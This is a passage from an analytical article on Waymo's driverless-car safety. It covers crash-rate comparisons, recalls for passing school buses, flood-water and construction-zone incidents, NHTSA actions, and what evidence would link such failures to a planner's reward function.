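| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 |
| All types, including those not listed | 645 | 111 |

The total is 83% lower than expected, close to the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found independently. Rear-end crashes now make up half of the remaining crashes. The Waymo car was probably in front in most of them, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A reward that, like PDMS, counts only at-fault collisions would leave out many of these crashes.

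The crash figures are good evidence about the whole service, which includes lidar, detailed maps, remote assistants and restrictions on where the cars may go. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Waymo has not published crash rates for the same system without it.

### Failures that don't count as crashes

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so these incidents do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). According to the filing, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on to get out of the way because their software determined that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle.

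The feature that makes room for priority vehicles already existed, but it began to cause this behaviour after an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. According to a complaint letter quoted by GovTech, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

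On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin passed another stopped school bus for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers commit this violation too, and crash statistics leave out both their violations and Waymo's.

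On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The resulting flood recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

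The recall report does not give the cause of this behaviour. It could be a reward with too small a penalty for entering water, a hand-written rule to slow down for all standing water, or a perception system that cannot reliably estimate the water's depth.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars also entered closed sections of freeway. Six drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo's update changed how the cars prioritize hazards and how they recognize construction zones. A different reward for the planner might correct the first problem but not the second.

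The onboard check evidently did not prevent these incidents, and none of the three recall reports mentions it. It may have had no limit that covered these situations, or relied on the same mistaken information as the planner.

Emergency crews have complained about driverless cars in general. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA said it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" (quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that NHTSA rejected the description of these incidents as rare "edge cases" and wanted proposed solutions by the end of July. The letter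 named no company, so it gives no rate of such incidents for Waymo.

Stopping too readily can also cause harm. Engadget summarizes a TechCrunch investigation into dozens of injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers, including whiplash from sudden stops. A planner that brakes hard for harmless objects may have few collisions and still injure the people in the car.

### Federal standards remain at an early stage

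On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced work on the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes the effort as a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for such standards. The announcement set no requirements for cars. A later Streetsblog commentary still describes the standards as under development, and there is no sign of a proposed rule.

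Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA had withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles a month before the announcement. Companies must report certain crashes, but IIHS points out that they don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

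A performance standard could require a car to wait for a school bus, however the developer trained it. Testing cars against that standard may be more useful for road safety than examining the reward function, because it would also catch faults in perception, fixed rules and remote assistance, though it would not show why a car failed.

### What would connect a failure to a reward

No public record traces any of these failures to a reward. The school-bus recall comes closest to describing a conflict between goals, but the conflict could lie in a learned policy or in priorities that engineers wrote by hand. Different evidence would be needed for each possible cause:

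| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The reward favoured the wrong choice | The returns of two simulated drives that differ only in that choice |
| Training rarely included the situation | The number of such scenes in training and how the planner drove in them |
| Perception or prediction was wrong | The plan that the car makes from the same recording once someone corrects that information |
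| A fixed rule overrode the planner | The plan before and after the rule took effect |
| The onboard check missed the danger | The check's record for that plan |

Suppose the reward gave 1 point for each second of normal progress, deducted 5 for blocking a priority vehicle, and had no penalty for passing a stopped school bus. A car that waited 30 seconds and seemed to block the bus would score 35 points lower than one that drove past. With the actual terms and weights, anyone could do the same calculation for the school-bus incidents.

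Even if the reward ranks the two drives wrongly, it might not have caused the failure, since imitation or a fixed rule could have outweighed it. A stronger test would retrain the planner with only the reward changed, then run both versions several times on a simulation of the incident. If the new version waited for the bus and the old one still drove past, the reward would be the likely cause. Waymo has the recordings and the Simulator to run this test and could publish the result without publishing the reward.
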